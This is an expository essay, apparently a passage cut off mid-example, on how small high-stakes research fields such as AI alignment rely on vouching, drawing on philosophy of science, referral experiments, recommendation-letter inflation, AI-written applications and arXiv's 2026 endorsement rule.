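# Vouching and reputational trust in small, high-stakes research fields

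## How small research fields come to rely on vouching

Vouching means telling a decision-maker, with one's own reputation at stake, that a person or a project deserves trust. Small research fields rely heavily on it when deciding whom to hire, whom to fund and whose results to believe. Suppose a researcher whom nobody at a foundation has met applies for a year's salary to work on a technical problem. She has two unpublished drafts and a degree in a neighbouring subject. Perhaps twenty people in the world could judge whether her plan makes sense; one of them used to supervise her, a few compete with her, and most are too busy to read forty pages for a stranger. The programme officer can work through the drafts and understand a third of them, or ring one of the twenty, whom the foundation has funded before, and ask whether she is any good.

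Someone who tells a foundation over the phone, "I worked beside her for six months, and you should fund her", has vouched for a researcher. That person is the voucher, the researcher is the candidate, and the foundation is the decision-maker. Vouching is also called endorsement.

The phone call is tempting partly because of arithmetic. lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, tells prospective applicants to Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and fund dozens or hundreds of people. With a hundred people and about 230 working days, that comes to a little over two days each, and leaves no time at all for the applicants whom the grantmaker rejects. (Teams that apply together save some of it.)

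Endorsements are easy to confuse with credentials, reputation, peer review and deference to experts, which decision-makers also use. A university gives the same credential to everybody who meets its standard, years before anyone knows what job or grant the holder will apply for. A voucher tells one decision-maker about one candidate, and can mention things no certificate records, such as whether the candidate admits mistakes. Reputation is what a community generally believes about someone, so a decision-maker has no particular person to question about it or to blame when it turns out wrong. Peer reviewers judge a piece of work, usually anonymously, and editors try to pick reviewers with no close tie to the author, whereas a voucher is useful because of such a tie. Deference means believing what experts say about their own subject, as a patient believes a cardiologist about the heart, but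 the family doctor who recommended the cardiologist was vouching.

A field is small and high-stakes when few people can judge its work, when feedback comes late or never, and when trusting the wrong person has serious consequences. Each of these conditions makes it more attractive to call a colleague and ask whether someone can be trusted.

The usual ways of assessing a stranger work less well in a field with few competent judges. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe a field study of an interdisciplinary team whose members had to decide how far to believe one another. The members questioned their colleagues and noticed how well each could explain the work. They also looked at formal indicators, such as the prestige of an institution or a journal. Questioning someone helps only if the questioner understands the answers. A young field with a few hundred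 members may not yet have journals and institutions with meaningful rankings, but it does have people who have worked with each other.

When feedback is slow, candidates have no track record for funders to judge. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in that field, a grantmaker explains that feedback in policy work is so weak and slow that even advocates can hardly tell which of their own actions helped. A funder who cannot rank candidates by results will ask somebody who has watched them work. But the voucher gets no feedback either. Someone who has worked beside a candidate can learn within months whether she is diligent and honest, but it may take ten years to find out whether her ideas are any good. A voucher who never learns how past recommendations turned out has no chance to get better at making them.

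A bad choice can do serious harm, so evidence about character is valuable, but papers provide little of it. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, quotes a senior scientist who found out that a postdoctoral researcher in her group had invented the data behind an apparently groundbreaking result. She had stopped reviewing his original data after the first exciting findings, and had been presenting the result to others. A funder would want to hear about such a person from someone who knows him, but the obvious person to call would have been this scientist, who didn't know about the fabrication until she discovered it herself.

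### Why researchers cannot check for themselves

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gives the standard argument that scientists cannot avoid relying on vouching by looking at the evidence themselves.

1. The evidence behind one person's beliefs is more than that person could ever gather. Some of it takes years of training even to read, and not everybody could complete the training. (Hardwig offers his own losing struggle with freshman calculus as a sign that he might never be able to check relativity.)
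2. A layperson can still have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim. The layperson's reasons concern the expert, namely that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. They add nothing to the evidence for the claim, and somewhere along the chain there has to be a person who actually holds that evidence.
3. Scientists are laypeople towards most of their own field. They do not repeat each other's experiments unless a result is important and something about it looks fishy, and most of their citations are appeals to authority.
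4. A scientist who uses a colleague's result therefore depends on the colleague's having done the work competently and reported it honestly. In a later article, from 1991, Hardwig spelled this out as a matter of character: the colleague must be truthful, competent, conscientious and a fair judge of the limits of his or her own knowledge.

Hardwig concludes that much scientific knowledge rests on trust in people. In his view, either individuals can know things without having the evidence for them, or only the community knows those things.

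Hardwig's argument depends mostly on the third premise, which he supports with the example of a particle physics paper that had 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took another 50. The physicists then went through millions of photographs and 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that mattered. Five groups shared the analysis, and one of them, with 40 physicists and technicians, spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own paper was produced. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might call for.

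Hardwig's answer for a layperson who does not know who the experts are is to ask other experts to vouch for someone. The layperson, B, has grounds for trusting the judgement of the vouching expert, C, and C has grounds for thinking that the first expert, A, can back up the claim. Hardwig acknowledges that this does not restore anyone's independence, since B now depends on two people instead of one.

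The main objection is that science has better safeguards than researchers' character. If a result matters, somebody will try to repeat it, and researchers will stop cooperating with a colleague they catch cheating. Miller and Freiman describe a 1987 version of this objection, in which Blais models the exchange of results as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better over time by cooperating. In his model, researchers can keep each other honest out of self-interest by rewarding reliable colleagues and punishing unreliable ones, without having to judge anyone's character.

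Hardwig replied in the 1991 article that institutional sanctions for fraud are often absent or ineffective, so they cannot be what makes scientists trustworthy. Miller and Freiman report that Frost-Arnold later added that some exchanges happen only once, that some researchers never discover a colleague's deception, and that a graduate student is in no position to retaliate against a professor. Replication can also be slow. A physicist on the 99-author paper told Hardwig that he expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years. That technique would probably expose a wrong number, but other people would have been using the number in the meantime.

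Hardwig concedes much of the objection in his first article. He writes that bias and bad faith matter less among peers, because peers can test each other's arguments and will expose the culprits. This is hard to reconcile with his third premise, that peers mostly do not test each other's arguments. In a field with twenty competent judges, the premise seems closer to the truth than the concession, because exposing someone takes a judge with a free month and a reason to be suspicious.

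Machery raises a different objection. He accepts that scientists depend on each other but denies that they have to trust each other. On his account, trusting a colleague's report means assuming that the colleague has good reasons for it, while relying on the colleague means assuming only that he or she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on the best hitter without trusting him to hit, since even the best rarely hit more than 350 times in 1,000. A lost hiker follows an unsure stranger's directions and asks again at the next chance. Machery thinks scientists could rely on one another in the same way, and would be justified as long as they went by genuine indicators of competence and intention.

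This seems right but incomplete, and it doesn't rule out vouching, because an endorsement can be one of those indicators. But the baseball manager has a season of statistics on every player. A funder looking at a newcomer to a field with slow feedback may have nothing comparable, and then the hard part is working out which indicators are genuine.

### From gentlemen to invisible colleges

The founders of the Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in London in 1660, took the motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "on nobody's word". In *Trust, Honesty, and the Authority of Science*, the historian Steven Shapin (1995) argues that in practice they relied massively on other people's word. Only a handful of people saw most of the Society's "public" experiments, and fewer still repeated them. Robert Boyle, its best-known experimenter, used the word "crucial" for an experiment in which the mercury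 in a barometer fell as it was carried up the Puy-de-Dôme, a mountain in France. Boyle learned of the result from Blaise Pascal, who learned of it from his brother-in-law, who had made the climb. Shapin argues more generally that people can recognise experts only because they believe those who vouch for them.

In *A Social History of Truth*, Shapin argues that English natural philosophers decided whom to believe by adopting the gentleman's code of honour, civility and integrity. A man of independent means supposedly had no reason to lie. Historians have disputed how much this explains. Schuster (2020) teaches the thesis but also directs students to *Blind Trust*, a critique he and A. B. H. Taylor published in 1997. The code also excluded people, and Wintroub (2019) argues in *The pharmakon of 'If'* that exclusions by faith, gender and class made up much of what was distinctive about this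 experimental culture.

The Royal Society's rules also required vouching. From about 1730, at least three fellows had to sign a paper recommending each candidate for election, and they commonly stated that they did so from personal knowledge.

Boyle had used the phrase "invisible college" in the 1640s for a circle of like-minded acquaintances. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, revived it in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) to describe groups of perhaps a hundred researchers in one specialty who sent each other drafts, visited each other's laboratories and heard about results well before the journals printed them. The sociologist Diana Crane studied such groups in *Invisible Colleges* (1972), including rural sociologists and mathematicians who worked on finite groups, and found that a few very productive people linked most of the others together. Science had grown enormously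 since Boyle, but much of its daily work still went on in circles small enough for people to know one another.

### Trust by personal contact: the sapphire measurements

Harry Collins's (2001) sociological study *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* uses one case to show what knowing someone adds to reading their papers. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly it stops ringing after a knock, and physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

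Western physicists had reasons both to believe and to doubt the Russians. Mistakes in measuring Q nearly always make it come out too low, which counted in the Russians' favour. But cheating would have been easy, the Russian crystals might have been special, and outsiders did not know how to rank Russian research groups. Braginsky had some support from the Caltech theorist Kip Thorne, who in Collins's words had effectively been his "sponsor" in the West for two decades. Even so, a Moscow scientist told Collins that some Western universities had let the group know they did not trust its findings.

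In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon after, one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They measured no high Q on either visit, but a few days in Moscow had convinced the Scots that the results were real. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind. The Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it and never measured a Q above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that in a study of the paranormal such a sequence would nearly count as disproof. The Glasgow leader still believed him. In June 1999 Checkhov came back with another crystal, and after a week they measured a Q of over 100 million.

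The visits passed on both tacit knowledge and trust. Tacit knowledge means skills that people pick up from each other in person and that nobody has written down. Checkhov hung his crystals on fine silk thread, which he sometimes greased by running it across the bridge of his nose, and he would make tiny adjustments for days before he accepted a reading. When asked how he had come to trust Checkhov, the Glasgow leader first said that after a week's work with someone "you either trust them or you don't". When Collins pressed him, he explained that Checkhov would predict that a change to the apparatus would make things worse, the group would make the change, and things would get worse. So the group had tested Checkhov's judgment in many small ways during the week, and he had kept passing.

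The case also counters the objection from replication, because replication here depended on trust. The Western groups kept trying through years of failure because they already found the Moscow results somewhat credible, and Glasgow redoubled its efforts after the visits. This is only one case, though, and the trusted person turned out to be right. A group that spent the same three weeks working on a charming fraud's crystal would have come away with much the same trust.

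### Network terms

Sociologists call a relationship through which two people can pass information or help a tie. A weak tie links acquaintances, who usually hear different things from a person's close friends because they move in different circles. Thorne's tie to Braginsky was hardly weak after twenty years, but like many weak ties, it joined two groups that otherwise had little contact. Closure is the degree to which a person's contacts also know one another. It is high among the members of one laboratory, and was close to nil between Glasgow and Moscow before 1998. Homophily is the tendency of people to know and recommend people like themselves, as Boyle's gentlemen did.

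Vouching also relies on trust being transitive, so that if A trusts B and B trusts C, A can trust C. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* treats transitivity as one part of an ideal that few communities meet. Those that do tend to have between three and fifteen members, and they can isolate themselves from the people around them. A research field of several hundred people is much larger, so an endorsement that crosses it will usually pass between people who only partly trust each other.

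### AI alignment as a present-day case

AI alignment, the effort to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, is a small, high-stakes field whose members have written a good deal about how it hires and funds. Nobody has a firm count of its members. In May 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on lukeprog's post, estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety, which includes policy and governance as well as alignment. He extended Stephen McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025 along an exponential curve. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, because McAleese had undercounted staff at AI companies and missed relevant academics, and that the model behind the estimates was untrustworthy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives Benjamin Todd's 2023 count as the latest high-quality figure. The same review forecasts that 2,000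 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field in 2026 alone, which is hard to reconcile with a workforce of 1,400 unless many of them leave or already worked in it. Even at three times Abramovitch's figure, the whole field would be smaller than the staff of one large university, and between 30 and 60 grantmakers handle its funding.

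## What an endorsement conveys: information, a stake or a favour

When one of those few dozen grantmakers rings a colleague about an applicant and the colleague says "fund her", the advice may reflect three quite different things. The colleague may know something about the applicant that the grantmaker doesn't, such as how she behaves when an experiment fails. The colleague may have something to lose if she does badly, and so would have kept quiet if in doubt. Or the colleague may simply like her and want her to have a salary.

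A grantmaker has reason to believe a colleague's endorsement only if the colleague knows the applicant's work or has put their own reputation at stake. An endorsement given as a favour to a friend can still sway a grantmaker who wants to stay on good terms with the colleague. But it is no evidence that the friend is a strong applicant, because the colleague would have done the same for a weak one.

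Unfortunately, the knowledge and the favour tend to come from the same relationship. The colleague learned what the applicant is like by sitting at the next desk for six months, and the two became friends in that time. A grantmaker who ignored all endorsements from friends would lose most of the information along with the favours.

A voucher's stake is a reason to trust an endorsement only if the voucher also knows something about the candidate. Someone who would lose his job over a bad recommendation still has nothing useful to say about a candidate he has never met. If he does know something, the stake gives him a reason to be honest about it, to think harder before answering, and perhaps to keep an eye on the candidate afterwards. In a small field, the stake is mostly social collateral (valued relationships that the voucher would lose by betraying trust) and rarely money.

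### The arithmetic of endorsing and refusing

Suppose that 100 people apply for grants and 10 of them are excellent. A strict voucher who knows them all endorses 80% of the excellent candidates and 20% of the others, which is 8 excellent candidates and 18 others. An endorsement should therefore raise a decision-maker's estimate of the chance that a candidate is excellent from 10% to about 31% (8 in 26).

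The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a candidate is excellent start at 1 to 9. The voucher is four times as likely to endorse an excellent candidate as another one (80% against 20%), so an endorsement multiplies the odds by four. That gives 4 to 9, or 31% as before. Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio.

Now take a lenient voucher with 100 friends, of whom 10 are again excellent. He endorses 90% of the excellent friends and 60% of the rest. His likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, and his endorsement raises the chance that a friend is excellent from 10% to only about 14%.

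| Out of 100 candidates, 10 of them excellent | Strict voucher | Lenient voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent candidates endorsed | 8 | 9 |
| Other candidates endorsed | 18 | 54 |
| Candidates refused | 74 | 37 |
| Chance that an endorsed candidate is excellent | 31% | 14% |
| Chance that a refused candidate is excellent | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The lenient voucher misses fewer excellent people than the strict one does. His endorsements are weak because of the 54 others who got one too. A voucher's refusals are what give the endorsements their value, and someone who endorses everybody has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, which leaves the decision-maker where she started. (The refusals have to fall on the right people, of course. Turning down three candidates in four by rolling dice also gives a ratio of 1.)

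The bottom row shows, a bit surprisingly, that a refusal from the lenient voucher is just as damning as one from the strict voucher. But the decision-maker will seldom hear of either, because people who expect a refusal ask somebody else, and a voucher who doesn't want to recommend someone can always claim to be too busy. A grantmaker who has had five glowing endorsements from the same person cannot tell whether they were for the best five of thirty candidates or the only five who asked. She can learn something by asking whom else he considered, or where this candidate ranks among the people he has supervised.

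The example also assumes that the lenient voucher's friends are no better than other applicants. If 30 in 100 of them were excellent, his endorsement would raise a candidate's chance of being excellent to 39%, above the 31% from the strict voucher's endorsement. But the grantmaker would have put the chance at 30% as soon as she knew that the candidate was his friend, so most of the increase would come from the friendship rather than the endorsement.

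### Why recommendation letters inflate

Leniency spreads in letters of recommendation, and the same numbers can explain why. Suppose half of all professors are as strict as the strict voucher, while the other half write a strong letter for every student who asks. An admissions committee that cannot tell the two kinds apart will see strong letters for 90% of excellent students and 60% of the others. These rates match the lenient voucher's, so a strong letter raises a student's chance of being excellent to 14%.

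When a strict professor writes a strong letter, the committee puts his student at 14% instead of the 31% that the letter deserves. When he declines to write one, the student drops to 2.7%. If he wrote strong letters for everybody, all his students would be at 14%. His strictness hurts the students he turns down without helping the others, so a professor who cares about his students has good reason to stop being strict. As more professors stop, the committee's estimate for a student with a strong letter falls towards 10%, which is what it would be without any letters.

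Recommendation letters can become inflated without anyone telling an outright lie. "Among the strongest students I have taught" is easy to write and nearly impossible to disprove. Committees respond by looking for smaller signs, such as the letter's length, whether it describes any particular piece of work, and what it leaves out. An honest letter about a good but unexceptional student then starts to look like a warning, which pushes the remaining honest writers to inflate theirs as well.

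The argument assumes that the reader cannot tell strict writers from lenient ones, which is a weak assumption in small fields. Where twenty people do most of the vouching, a grantmaker may know which of them praise everybody. A strict voucher's endorsement is then worth 31% again, and he has a reason to stay strict. This is perhaps the best argument for vouching in a small field, but it depends on the grantmaker learning how earlier recommendations turned out, which can take years.

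### What referrers know: an experiment with online workers

Real vouchers may know less than the imaginary ones. Economists have tested them mostly through job referrals, in which a worker proposes someone for a job with the same employer. Simply comparing referred employees with others doesn't settle much, because the employer has already chosen whom to hire and may have held referred candidates to a lower standard.

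Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment*, got round this by becoming the employer. They worked on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance jobs. As Pallais (2014), in an earlier paper on the experiments, explains, the researchers hired workers, asked them to refer others, and then hired every applicant, referred or not. The three experiments covered 1,266 people, by the count in J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*. (J-PAL is a network of economists who run randomised trials.)

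In one experiment, workers answered questions about an airline's flight website every other day for 12 days. The job was dull and spread out, so the researchers could see who would keep turning up. The referred workers did better and fewer of them dropped out, and the researchers could not explain the difference by what they could observe about the applicants beforehand. So the referrers had passed on information that the applications didn't contain.

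A rival explanation is that referred workers try harder to avoid embarrassing the friend who got them the job. To test this, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, Pallais and Sands randomly split the referred workers into two groups and designed one group's conditions to minimise the referrer's influence. They found no evidence that workers put in more effort because of how their performance might affect the friendship or the referrer's standing with the firm.

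In another of the experiments, people worked in teams, and referred workers did particularly well when they worked directly with the person who had referred them. An employer who has the two work together would benefit from this, but a funder who pays the candidate to work alone or in another city would not.

### What a stake adds: Kolkata

The oDesk referrers evidently knew something useful and passed it on. Elsewhere, people have stronger reasons to refer a relative. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, set up a temporary laboratory in Kolkata, India, to see what happens when a referrer's own money depends on whom they refer. In their sample, 45% of employees had already helped a friend or relative get a job with their current employer.

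The researchers recruited men from a random sample of households, paid them to do a cognitive task, and offered them a finder's fee for bringing someone else to do it. They randomly assigned the type of fee. Some men were offered a fixed sum, while for others part of the fee depended on how well the new person performed.

How the men were paid for a referral affected whom they referred. According to J-PAL, men whose fee depended heavily on the referred worker's performance were 7 percentage points less likely to refer a relative and 8 points more likely to refer a coworker than men on a fixed fee. Both groups knew the same kinds of people, so the difference seems to come from the money a man could lose by favouring a relative. A man on a fixed fee could give a relative the day's work without risking any of his fee.

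The results also depended on the referrer's own ability. Men who had done well on the task could pick out others who would do well, but did so only when their pay depended on how the person they referred performed. Men who had done badly showed little ability to find good performers, however they were paid.

This is the clearest evidence that a good referrer needs both knowledge and a stake. Able referrers without a stake knew who was good but brought somebody else, and a stake didn't help referrers who couldn't judge. A grantmaker who asks only whether a voucher has something to lose would have been misled by half of these men, and one who asks only whether the voucher is able would have been misled by many of the others.

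A stake can also work after someone has chosen whom to refer, by leading them to put pressure on that person. Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015), in *Referrals*, separated this effect from the effect on the choice itself. They studied clients of a South African lender who could earn a bonus by referring a friend for a loan. Some clients were told they would get the bonus if the lender approved the friend, others only if the friend repaid. After approval, the researchers surprised some of the clients by changing the terms. They could then compare clients who had chosen a friend with repayment in mind with clients who only later had a reason to care about it. They found that pressure had large effects on repayment. They found no sign that clients had picked more reliable friends, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

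That seems at odds with the oDesk findings, where the friendship produced no visible extra effort. One difference is that the South African referrers had money at stake and could nag a friend to make a payment. A research supervisor can likewise nag a former student to send in a report on time, but it is harder to push the student into having better ideas.

### Referrals in large firms

Experiments with short, simple jobs don't show what happens in ordinary careers. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) used personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. The firms were more likely to hire referred applicants than others, and referred applicants were more likely to accept an offer, even though the two groups had similar skills on paper.

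Once hired, referred workers were about as productive as other workers on most measures, but they were much less likely to quit. Referred truckers also had fewer accidents, and referred employees in the high-technology firms produced more patents. In call centres and trucking, where the researchers could calculate profit per worker, referred workers generated substantially more profit. In the 2013 version of the study, Burks and colleagues traced this difference to workers referred by highly productive employees, which fits what happened in Kolkata.

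The main benefit of a referral to an employer seems to be that the person hired is more likely to stay. Hoffman (2017), in *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries*, lists lower turnover and lower recruiting costs among the possible benefits, but qualifies higher productivity with "possibly". This caution is notable because Hoffman co-wrote the nine-firm study.

### From call centres to research

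These studies apply to research on some points and hardly at all on others. They are most convincing about reliability. Answering dull questions for 12 days isn't so different from cleaning a dataset, and a person who has shared an office with the candidate will know whether they finish that kind of work.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about judging the quality of ideas. The Kolkata task had right answers, so the researchers could score it on the spot, and a referrer who had just done it knew fairly well what it required. Nobody can score a research plan that way, and two able scientists may disagree about one for a decade. If poor performers can't identify good ones even for a simple task, the problem is presumably worse when judging takes years of training, but none of these experiments tested that.

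The patents come closest to research because they count inventive output among skilled people, and the referred employees produced more of them. But nobody assigned the referrals at random, and a friend in the firm may also help a newcomer join a better team, so we can't conclude from the patents that the referrers spotted talent. The experiments also compare typical workers, while a research funder is often looking for the one applicant in a hundred whose work will matter far more than everyone else's. Someone who vouches for applicants might be good at screening out the unreliable ones and still be unable to identify that one.

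It would be a mistake to assume that these effects are the same size in small research fields, but the mechanisms are simple enough that they probably carry over. People know things about their associates that applications leave out, and they are more careful with that knowledge when they stand to lose something by being wrong.

### When anyone can write a good application

A decision-maker also has to weigh an endorsement against the other evidence available, which for most applicants has been something they wrote. Until recently, a reader could learn something about an applicant from a well-written application just because writing one took effort. The economist Anaïs Galdin explained in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers on Freelancer.com, a marketplace much like oDesk, receive around 60 applications within a few minutes of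 posting a job. An applicant whose letter clearly responded to that particular job used to stand out.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened when large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made application letters take almost no effort to write. They measured how closely each application fitted the job posting. Before the models arrived, employers would pay noticeably more for a worker whose application closely fitted the posting, but afterwards they would not.

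To estimate the effect on hiring as a whole, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market in which abler workers find it worthwhile to put more effort into applying. They then simulated that market with letters that revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Because the simulation assumes that employers have found nothing to replace the letter, these figures are better read as an estimate of what the letters used to be worth than as a measurement of the market today.

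Experiments show smaller effects in the same direction. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Bo Cowgill and colleagues found that generative AI cut evaluators' ability to tell skilled from less skilled candidates by 4–9%, according to Columbia Business School. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants. The better letters did not win more interviews, because the improvement was mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using the models, they put more value on good letters written by people, which helps an applicant only if the recruiter can tell that a person wrote the letter.

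Once everybody's application is good, endorsements don't become any more accurate, but they make a larger relative difference. In the earlier example, one candidate in ten is excellent. Suppose that a good application used to multiply the odds by 3, that a strict voucher's endorsement still multiplies them by 4, and that the two are independent. A candidate with both used to have a 57% chance of being excellent, and a candidate with only a good application had a 25% chance. Once every application is good, those chances fall to 31% and 10%. The endorsed candidate used to be a little over twice as likely as the other to be excellent and is now three times as likely. An outsider with no endorsement can no longer get noticed by writing a good application, which was the one thing she could do by herself.

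An employer can respond in other ways, such as by setting a work test, which scores candidates on a sample of the job's real tasks. But setting and marking a test takes longer than making a phone call.

### arXiv's endorsement rule

The largest experiment in replacing a credential with vouching is under way at arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. arXiv has long required an endorsement before someone's first submission in a subject. Most academics used to get one automatically because they had an email address at a recognised university or laboratory.

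On 21 January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an institutional address alone. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, while people who have already posted in the same section do not. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, arXiv still endorses people automatically if they have both an institutional address and a claim to a paper that a co-author submitted. A newcomer must therefore either have already worked with an insider or persuade one to help.

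The reason was a flood of fraudulent papers, many of them AI-generated. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people". Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, had told Data & Society, a research institute, that the surge came mainly from new submitters, not long-standing contributors. If so, a check on newcomers was a sensible place to start. He also said that meaningless papers that are polished and full of citations are often impossible to spot without careful reading.

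Such an endorsement conveys little information, by design. arXiv tells endorsers that they are not doing peer review. They should know the person or see the paper, but they need not read it closely or check that it is right. They are supposed to refuse someone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field. The endorser's stake is also small. arXiv can suspend a person's ability to endorse, but it keeps each endorsement private, so a careless endorser loses no standing among colleagues. A supervisor needs only a minute to endorse a student as a favour.

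Unlike a recommendation letter, arXiv's endorsement form lets an endorser say that a candidate is unsuitable, and arXiv records the answer as a negative vote. Its administrators can therefore learn of refusals that a grantmaker would never hear about, unless the endorser ignores the email.

Submissions to arXiv have kept growing despite the tighter rule. arXiv received about 26,000 in September 2025, a record at the time. A year later, eight months into the new rule, it received 40,363, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. From 1 October 2026 arXiv also limited how many papers each person may submit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers that month.

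The endorsement rule can't prevent the sharp increase in submissions per author that Boboris describes. The endorser vouches for a person once, before the first paper, and the person can then use a language model to write the next twenty. The rule may well have kept out a lot of rubbish, but it is hard to say what would have happened without it.

### Mass-produced and traded endorsements

AI can make endorsements easier to write, just as it has made applications easier to write. A busy professor can ask a language model for a warm, detailed letter about a student she barely remembers. Detail used to be a fairly good sign that the writer knew the candidate, as a tailored cover letter was a good sign of interest, but both are becoming less reliable.

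One established arXiv author has published instructions for strangers who want an endorsement, with several "gates" to pass. The author requires the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review, because reading every paper in depth takes too long. This is a reasonable way to handle the email, and more careful than arXiv requires. But if the endorser has only the stranger's draft to go on, arXiv could run an AI review itself, and the endorser adds no personal knowledge of the stranger, which was the point of asking an endorser.

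Endorsements can also be bought or swapped. The men in Kolkata who received a fixed fee were in effect selling referrals, and even the able ones did not refer able people. An employer who pays staff a flat bonus for every successful referral gives them much the same incentive. arXiv discourages the crudest version of this by telling authors not to email large numbers of endorsers at once.

The objection is strong against written endorsements from people the decision-maker doesn't know, but weaker against a phone call, where a grantmaker can ask exactly what the voucher saw the candidate do and follow up on a vague answer. A language model also cannot give a voucher more credibility. Someone who has called three people the best student of the decade will not be very convincing about a fourth, provided the earlier calls went to the same grantmaker or to grantmakers who talk to each other.

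Traded endorsements are harder to deal with, and they arise more easily in a small field. If a field has only twenty competent judges, each will eventually want something from most of the others, whether a reference for a student or a kind word about a grant. Two of them can praise each other's students for years without ever agreeing to, and both may sincerely believe the students deserve the praise.

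## How close-knit networks keep endorsers honest, and where that stops

The other eighteen might deter two such judges from trading praise. Suppose one of the two, a professor, recommends a weak student to a laboratory. The head of the laboratory finds out within a year and complains to a colleague, who also knows the professor and passes the complaint on. Soon people are slower to return the professor's calls, and his next student, who may be excellent, has a harder time finding a job. If the professor expects this, he won't recommend the weak student.

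The sociologist Ronald Burt breaks this reasoning into steps in *The Network Structure of Social Capital* (2000). When two people have mutual acquaintances, how they treat each other becomes public. A good reputation then matters more to anyone who hopes to deal with those acquaintances later, so both people take more care to appear cooperative and can trust each other more confidently. The argument depends on closure, meaning that the acquaintances also know one another. If the professor's contacts didn't, he could disappoint one without the others finding out.

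The argument is hard to test because nobody ever has to carry out a threat that works perfectly, so there are no punishments to observe. Scholars also disagree about the argument's best-known historical example.

### Diamonds and medieval trade

The sociologist James Coleman made the argument famous with the example of New York's wholesale diamond merchants. In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), he described how a merchant would hand another a bag of stones to examine in private, with no contract or insurance in case the other swapped a good stone for a poor one. The merchants came largely from one Jewish community, whose members married into each other's families and prayed at the same synagogues, so a thief would have lost his family, friends and congregation along with his business.

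In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economist Avner Greif made a similar argument about the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and whose letters survived in a synagogue storeroom in Cairo. A merchant in Egypt who sent goods to Sicily needed an agent there to sell them, and couldn't watch what the agent did with the money. Greif argued that the traders hired agents from among themselves, and that all of them would refuse to deal with an agent who had cheated any one of them. Around 1055, for instance, an agent in Jerusalem was accused of embezzlement, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped doing business with him until he paid compensation.

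Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They found that traders took disputes to court and went into business with people outside the group, and they thought Greif's examples of collective boycotts didn't support his claims. Greif replied in the same journal that many of their court cases concerned legal procedures unrelated to merchants and their agents, and that the letters as a whole supported his account. Even if lawsuits against agents were rare, that wouldn't settle the matter, since the threat of a lawsuit can also work without anyone suing.

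If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, courts backed even the standard example of trust through reputation. Vouching lacks that backing, because a funder can't sue a professor over a disappointing student. Cheats in both trades also had a fair chance of being caught. A diamond merchant can inspect the stones when they come back, and the Maghribi traders wrote to each other about prices, so a merchant could check an agent's accounts against other traders' reports.

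### Friendship as collateral

*Trust and Social Collateral* (Karlan, Mobius and colleagues, 2009) turns the argument into a model for calculating exactly how much one person can safely entrust to another. One of its examples, taken from Coleman, involves vouching. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 to get his ship out of an Amsterdam repair yard before the weekend. He telephoned a banker in London, who arranged by telex for a bank in Amsterdam to pay the yard. The Amsterdam bank had no connection with the shipowner, but it did have a relationship with the London banker, which would have been damaged if the shipowner had failed to pay.

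Suppose Sam wants to borrow Tess's car in a place without courts. Their friendship is worth 2 to each of them, in the same units as the car's value. If they have no friends in common, Tess can safely lend Sam a car worth up to 2. If the car were worth more, he would gain more by selling it than he would lose by ending the friendship.

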